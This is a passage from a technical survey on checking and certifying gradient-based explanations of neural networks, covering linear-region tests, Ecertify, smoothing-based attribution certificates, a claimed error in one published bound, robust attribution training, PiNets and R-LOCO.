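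The stability results were also mixed. After adversarial training, the maps changed less when the researchers added noise to the image, but the ratio of that change to the change in the network's outputs rose, by 5% to 19% for the plain gradient. Bhusal and colleagues consider this a drawback of adversarial training. The ratio may have risen partly because a robust network's outputs change less, which makes the denominator smaller. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during training lowered the ratio and raised the students' ratings further, to 3.33 and 3.14.

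The deeper objection is that people judge a map by whether it highlights what they would look at themselves. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water, so it would look wrong to most viewers and score badly against a box drawn around the boat. Srinivas and colleagues note that judging explanations by their appearance has led to methods that produce striking maps regardless of how the model behaves. BIG passes a basic test for this fault, because its maps change when Wang and colleagues randomise the network's weights, but the test shows only that the maps depend on the model in some way. DiffROAR offers stronger support for robust models' gradients, because its results don't depend on how a map looks to people.

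## Checking an explanation and choosing a method when the region is too small

For a small ReLU network, one can compute a range over which a gradient explanation is guaranteed to hold, and for other models one can compare real outputs with the gradient's predictions. If the range is too short, every alternative method has a drawback, often that it no longer explains the original model.

### A procedure for one model and one input

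1. Write down the change that the explanation should cover: which features may change, by how much, and whether they may change together. Also choose the output, which for a decision is the predicted class's lead over a rival. "Any pixel by up to eight levels" and "income alone, by up to $5,000" need very different checks.
2. If the network is piecewise linear and small enough, compute the region radius $d_B$ in a norm that suits the change. If it covers the whole change, the gradient is exact and the check is finished. For a change along a single line, comparing the activation patterns at the two ends is enough.
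3. Otherwise, choose several sizes η, from well below the stated change up to its full size, and several directions *u* of length 1. For each pair, compare the real output $f(x + \eta u)$ with the linear prediction $f(x) + \eta\,\nabla f(x)\cdot u$.
4. Include the changes that the reader is likely to make, the gradient's own direction and its opposite, some random directions, and a direction found by an attack that searches for the largest error.
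5. Report the largest size up to which every error stayed within a stated tolerance. Give this range, the tolerance and the directions alongside the explanation.

The tolerance should depend on the decision. An error of 0.4 is harmless if the predicted class leads by 20 but serious if it leads by 1.

The two-unit network used earlier shows why step 4 includes several kinds of direction. At the origin, its output is 1 and its gradient is (1, 0). The region radius is only 0.2, so we have to test an explanation meant to cover changes of up to 0.3. Along the gradient and against it, the gradient-based prediction is exact for changes up to that size. But raising $x_2$ by 0.3 lowers the output to 0.6, while the predicted change is zero. Only about 27% of random directions show any error at this size, so ten random tests would miss the problem about 4% of the time.

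Random tests are much weaker for images. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a random step typically moves only about 1/388 of its length along any given direction. A model can therefore pass thousands of random tests and still respond very differently to a change in one particular direction.

### Searching a whole neighbourhood with queries

Testing separate directions leaves the inputs between them unchecked. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) presents Ecertify, a method that searches for the largest cube around an input in which an explanation stays faithful. It uses only the model's outputs, so it works for models with no linear regions. Ecertify queries points in a cube and measures how well the explanation predicts each output. It then tries a larger cube if every point passes,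 or a smaller one if any point fails. An adaptive version concentrates its queries around the points with the worst results so far.

A failure is conclusive because it comes with an input at which the explanation is wrong. A pass is only probable. With *Q* uniformly random queries, the chance of overestimating the worst fidelity by more than a margin ε is at most

$$e^{-QF},$$

where *F* is the share of the tested region whose fidelity is within ε of the worst. If *F* is 1%, a thousand queries miss the problem with a probability of at most 0.00005. But suppose there are ten features and the explanation fails only when all ten rise by more than half the allowed amount. That corner fills about a millionth of the cube, and a thousand queries will miss it 99.9% of the time. Since *F* is unknown beforehand, a pass means much less when there are many features.

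Dhurandhar and colleagues point out that robustness certification is a special case of their problem, in which the explanation is a constant. Certifying a prediction doesn't certify a gradient, because the two checks compare the model with different functions.

### What each result allows one to say

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| $d_B$ covers the stated change | The gradient gives the exact effect of every such change |
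| $d_B$ is too small, but all tests pass | The gradient was accurate for the tested changes, and others remain uncertain |
| A test fails | The gradient is not reliable at that size, so the stated range must be shorter |
| A certified radius covers the change | The predicted class stays the same, but the gradient may not |
| $d_D \le d_B$ | The linear function locates the nearest change of class exactly |

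The easiest mistake is probably to read a certified radius as a range of linearity, since both are distances around the same input. At the origin of the two-unit network, for example, the certified radius extends past the edge of the linear region. The opposite mistake is to dismiss an explanation because $d_B$ is tiny, without running the tests.

Testing an explanation against probabilities instead of scores can hide errors. In a two-class model, if the predicted class's lead in score falls from 10 to 6, its probability falls by only 0.002, so almost any explanation would pass. Reporting only an average error, or reusing one input's range for another input, is also a mistake.

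### Averaging gradients over noise

If the gradient changes too quickly, one option is to average it over random noise, as SmoothGrad does. With Gaussian noise ξ, the averaged gradient is exactly the gradient of a different function, the smoothed model

$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}\,[f(x + \xi)].$$

An averaged gradient describes a wider neighbourhood than the plain gradient but is less accurate for small changes. For the two-unit network at the origin, averaging with a standard deviation of 0.2 gives a gradient of about (1, −0.63) instead of (1, 0), and the smoothed model's output is 0.93 instead of 1. If $x_2$ rises by 0.3, the original output falls by 0.4. The averaged gradient predicts a fall of 0.19, which is closer than the plain gradient's prediction of zero. If $x_2$ rises by only 0.1, the original output doesn't change, as the plain gradient predicts, but the averaged gradient still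 predicts a fall.

In return, the averaged gradient can't change abruptly. If no gradient of the original network is longer than *K*, the averaged gradient changes by at most about $0.8K/\sigma$ per unit of $\ell_2$ distance. A GloRo Net already stores a suitable *K*. The bound holds for the exact average, but in practice one has to estimate that average from samples.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify something simpler, namely whether each pixel stays among the most important. Their method works with any attribution:

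1. Add Gaussian noise to the image 100 times and compute an attribution map each time.
2. In each map, mark the top *K*% of pixels as important and the rest as unimportant.
3. Certify a pixel if a statistical test shows that it gets the same mark with probability above τ, and abstain otherwise.

A certified mark then holds for every perturbation smaller than $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, the $\ell_2$ radius is 0.10, and the confidence is 99.9%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of this size spread evenly over a 224-by-224 image changes each value by about 0.07 8-bit grey levels, less than a quarter of the typical rounding error.

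One study tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, including ResNet-152 and the transformer ViT-B/16, using 100 images. At the input layer of a ResNet-18, it could certify almost no pixels for the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients. Two methods did much better: RISE, which hides random parts of the image and averages the resulting scores, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the layers by fixed rules.

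The same experiments clearly show that an attribution can be stable and wrong. When Anani and colleagues took gradients at the ResNet-18's last spatial layer instead of the input, they could certify a large share of the pixels. But the maps were nearly constant grid patterns, stable because they hardly depended on the image. In a test with four photographs arranged in a square, the maps were no better than chance at picking out the photograph that matched the class.

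### A certificate that does not hold as stated

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, try to bound how much the direction of an entire smoothed map can change. They average an attribution over a ball of radius *r* around the input. If the input moves by ε, the old and new balls overlap, and only the parts outside the overlap can change the average. Let *h* be the smoothed attribution, *M* the greatest length of the original attribution, $V_S$ the volume of a ball, and $V_U$ the volume that belongs to exactly one of the two balls. The average can move by at most $MV_U/V_S$. Let *q* be this bound divided by $\|h\|_2$. Their theorem gives a lower bound of $1/\sqrt{1 + q^2}$ on the cosine similarity between the old and new maps.

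This lower bound on the cosine similarity can't be right in general. A ReLU network can compute $f(x) = |x|$. If we average its gradient over a distance of 1 on either side of the input, the average is 1 at *x* = 1 and −1 at *x* = −1, so the cosine similarity is −1. The two intervals don't overlap, so *q* = 2 and the formula gives a lower bound of 0.45. The formula treats a movement at right angles to *h* as the worst case, but a movement that also shortens *h* turns it further. The correct bound is $\sqrt{1 - q^2}$ for *q* below 1, and there is no guarantee for larger *q*.

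The correction matters because *q* exceeds 1 whenever the published formula gives less than 0.71. The reported values are all below that, at 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and 0.17 to 0.30 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so they don't support a guarantee. More samples wouldn't help, because for images with 150,528 values, two balls of radius 3.5 whose centres are 0.5 apart have practically no overlap.

The experiments are still evidence that smoothing helps against known attacks. On MNIST, none of the 200,000 attacked images in each setting had a similarity below the published bound. On CIFAR-10, smoothing Integrated Gradients for an ordinary network raised the rank correlation between the original and attacked maps from 0.17 to 0.38. Smoothing didn't help networks already trained for attribution robustness, and for one of them the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.45.

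### Testing a set of features on the original model

*Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) provides a different statistical guarantee that does not require smoothing. It treats an explanation as a set of features that gives a certain prediction when all the others are hidden, and measures how often that prediction stays the same when up to *r* hidden features are revealed. In one photograph, the patches selected by LIME were enough to give the prediction "loggerhead sea turtle", but revealing three more changed it to "coral reef".

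To estimate this rate within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, one needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random samples. For an error of five percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 runs of the original model. The number doesn't depend on the size of the model or the number of features.

Jin and colleagues tested transformers and ResNets on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, each divided into 196 patches. They also tested the language model RoBERTa on 10,653 short texts. On images, the features chosen by LIME and SHAP gave more stable predictions than those chosen by gradient-based methods. On text, the methods were hard to tell apart. An earlier method based on smoothing guarantees that *no* small addition changes the prediction, but only for the smoothed model. To cover just two added patches, it must hide each patch with 75% probability, which lowers accuracy considerably.

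A rate can be high despite an important exception. Suppose an explanation keeps 49 of the 196 patches, and restoring a particular one of the other 147 always changes the prediction. If up to ten of those 147 are restored at random, the prediction stays the same about 93% of the time. The rate also doesn't measure how the score responds to a change in a feature's value.

### Training for stable attributions

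If retraining is possible, MMR and ROLL can enlarge the linear regions of a small network. The attribution penalty of Chen and colleagues, described earlier, instead acts on the explanation itself. One version, IG-NORM, adds the penalty to the ordinary loss, and another, IG-SUM-NORM, adds it to the loss used in adversarial training. The researchers then attacked the Integrated Gradients maps while keeping the predictions the same. These are the results for flower photographs, where overlap is the share of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels that an attack left in place:

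| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Overlap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.76% | 0.00% | 8.12% | 0.50 |
| Adversarial | 83.82% | 41.91% | 55.87% | 0.78 |
| IG-NORM | 85.29% | 24.26% | 64.68% | 0.76 |
| IG-SUM-NORM | 82.35% | 47.06% | 66.33% | 0.80 |

Plain adversarial training achieves most of the improvement over ordinary training, and the special penalties add about ten percentage points of overlap. These figures are not guarantees, because a stronger attack might change the maps more.

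The penalty is also hard to minimise. It contains gradients, so minimising it requires second derivatives, and training became very unstable in deeper networks. On MNIST, the penalty was still between 10 and 20 when training stopped, while the ordinary loss was about 1.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a robust attribution need not be correct. For example, a method that always highlights the centre of the image would have perfect overlap under every attack. One has to test stability and faithfulness separately, because a model that passes only the stability test may have consistently misleading explanations.

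### Networks that output their own weights

Another approach is to build the linear formula into the network. For each input, such a network computes a set of weights and then uses them to form its output:

$$f(x) = w_0(x) + \sum_j w_j(x)\,x_j.$$

The weights reproduce the output exactly, but they don't have to describe the effect of a change, because they also depend on the input. The real derivative is

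$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k} = w_k(x) + \frac{\partial w_0}{\partial x_k} + \sum_j x_j\frac{\partial w_j}{\partial x_k},$$

and the last two terms can be large.

Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, show that a network can predict the right value with badly wrong weights. Suppose the true function is $x_1 + 3x_2$. Its value at the point (2, 4) is 14, which the network can produce with the correct weights (1, 3) or with (7, 0). The original design penalises the sum of the absolute weights to keep explanations short. This rules out (7, 0) but gives (0, 3.5), which also produces 14, a lower penalty than the correct weights.

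In an experiment with the function $1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$, the true slopes at one test point were 0.667 and 0.905. The network predicted almost as accurately as the noise in the data allowed, but its weights at that point were −0.005 and 0.009, which would have led a reader to conclude that neither feature mattered.

One remedy, local fidelity regularization, creates points between each training example and neighbours of the same class. It penalises the squared difference between the network's output at these points and the prediction from the example's own weights. With this penalty, the weights at the same test point became 0.656 and 0.913, with almost no loss of accuracy. On a synthetic benchmark with step-like functions, the error in the local slopes fell from 3.95 to 0.13, while LIME's error was 3.20. The ranking of features did not improve on every measure.

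The penalty only encourages agreement around training examples, although Hammer and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee. In classification, the neighbours have the same class, so the penalty tests the weights least in directions that lead to a different decision. The checking procedure is therefore worth running on these weights too. On seven real tabular datasets, the average area under the ROC curve, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, rose from 0.808 to 0.818. Ordinary logistic regression, which uses one set of weights for all cases, averaged 0.820.

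*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (Lobet and Chiaromonte, 2026) applies the idea to images with pointwise-interpretable networks, or PiNets. An encoder processes the image, a decoder produces one coefficient per pixel, and the network multiplies each pixel value by its coefficient and sums the products. Earlier, self-explaining neural networks (SENNs) used a similar sum over learned features instead of pixels. Lobet and Chiaromonte object that a reader then has to interpret both the features and their weights.

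PiNets were trained to detect triangles in artificial images, with 30 networks for each design. A PiNet with a very simple decoder classified accurately, but its maps located the triangles no better than chance. A decoder that preserved the spatial layout produced maps that highlighted the triangles. Giving the network the correct map for just 25 training images made its maps nearly perfect. PiNets took about twice as long to train as an ordinary classifier.

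The largest PiNet used Prithvi, a pretrained model for satellite images, as a fixed encoder. Training used only the numbers of flooded and dry pixels in each image, not their positions. The model's flood maps had an overlap of 0.26 with hand-drawn maps (shared area divided by combined area), compared with 0.33 for a network trained on the hand-drawn maps.

A PiNet's coefficients show exactly how much each term contributes to the final sum. But a deep network computes those coefficients from the input, so changing one pixel can change all of them. Predicting the effect of a change still requires the gradient or a direct test.

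### One explanation for a group of inputs

When single regions are too small, one can explain a group of similar inputs together. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, do this with R-LOCO ("regional leave out covariates"). For each feature, they fit a second model without that feature and record how much the error on each input increases. They then group inputs for which the same features matter and explain every member by the group's average increase in error for each feature.

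One test function was $x_1 + x_2$ when $x_6 \le 0$ and $x_3 + x_4$ otherwise. The task was to find the two features in the active formula. R-LOCO's top two features were correct 97% of the time, compared with 53% for LIME and 41% for Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. On a harder function with interactions between features, R-LOCO's accuracy fell to 67%. Giving it the correct groups raised its accuracy to 94%, so finding the groups is the main difficulty.

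Shapley values did poorly because they also average over inputs in which $x_6$ has the other sign. This is an error only if the goal is to explain the formula that applies at the input. The gradient does that perfectly for this function, but Amoukou and Brunel didn't include it in the comparison. R-LOCO is more useful for models without informative gradients, such as the tree-based XGBoost models in their tests on real tabular data. On diabetes data, hiding R-LOCO's top features reduced performance more than hiding those chosen by any competing method.

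R-LOCO's scores provably depend only on the active linear formula if the whole group lies inside one linear region. If some points lie outside that region, they introduce an error proportional to their share of the group. This condition is unrealistic for a network like Lee and colleagues' ordinary digit classifier, in which no two test images shared a region. The scores also have no sign, so an applicant could learn that income matters without learning whether a higher income helps.

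### Comparing the options

Only Jin and colleagues' method gives a statistical guarantee about an arbitrary original model, and that guarantee is about predictions, not slopes.

| Method | What is guaranteed | Over what range | Largest model shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified pixel marks (Anani and colleagues) | Certified pixels keep their marks in the smoothed map, with 99.9% confidence | $\ell_2$ distance of 0.10 | ViT-B/16 |
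| Uniform smoothing (Wang and Kong) | A minimum similarity between smoothed maps, but only after correction and if *q* < 1 | Chosen $\ell_2$ distance | ResNet-50, with no valid guarantee at the reported values |
| Stability of selected features (Jin and colleagues) | An estimate of how often the prediction survives, with chosen error and confidence | Up to *r* added features | Vision transformer and RoBERTa |
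| Robust attribution training (Chen and colleagues) | Nothing, only resistance to the attacks tried | Training radius | Classifier for flower photographs |
| Local fidelity regularization (Hammer and colleagues) | The weights reproduce the output | The input itself | Tabular networks with up to 1,636 features |
| PiNets (Lobet and Chiaromonte) | The coefficients reproduce the output | The input itself | Fixed Prithvi encoder with a trained decoder |
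| R-LOCO (Amoukou and Brunel) | The scores depend only on the active formula, if the group lies in one region | The group of inputs | XGBoost |
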